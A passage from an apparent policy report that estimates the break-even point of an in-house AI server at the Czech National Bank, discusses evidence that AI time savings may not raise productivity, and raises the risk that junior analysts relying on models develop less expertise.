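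In the optimistic case, each user saves the bank CZK 18,760 a year, so the server pays for itself with about 290 regular users. In the cautious case, each saves CZK 5,670, and the bank needs about 970. Both cases use invented inputs and leave out better quality, the server's other uses and the value of keeping confidential data in the building. Even so, they show that the division should first measure how many people use the tool regularly and how long its mistakes take to correct.

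Saved time is a gain only if staff use it for something useful. In *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가* (roughly, "Does adopting AI raise productivity?"), Suh, Oh and Yoon (2026) used a household survey to estimate that AI use cut working time in South Korea by an average of 3.8%, or about 1.5 hours a week. They estimated a potential productivity gain of only about 1.0%, and treated whether people actually produced more as a separate question. The European Central Bank, in a passage quoted by HumanProgress, also says that time savings raise productivity only if workers use the free hours to produce more and their employer can use the extra output. At the CNB, that output might be more inspections of financial firms or shorter waits for licences, so the division would have to measure these as well as the time saved.

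A one-year trial would also be too short to reveal a problem that Nakamura raised in his presentation on the Bank of Japan. He asked how a central bank would get experienced senior managers if AI agents took over the work of junior economists and analysts. If a junior analyst at the CNB stops drafting reports because a model does it faster, the saving appears in the first year's figures, but the bank may not find out for ten years whether that analyst learned enough to notice the model's mistakes.
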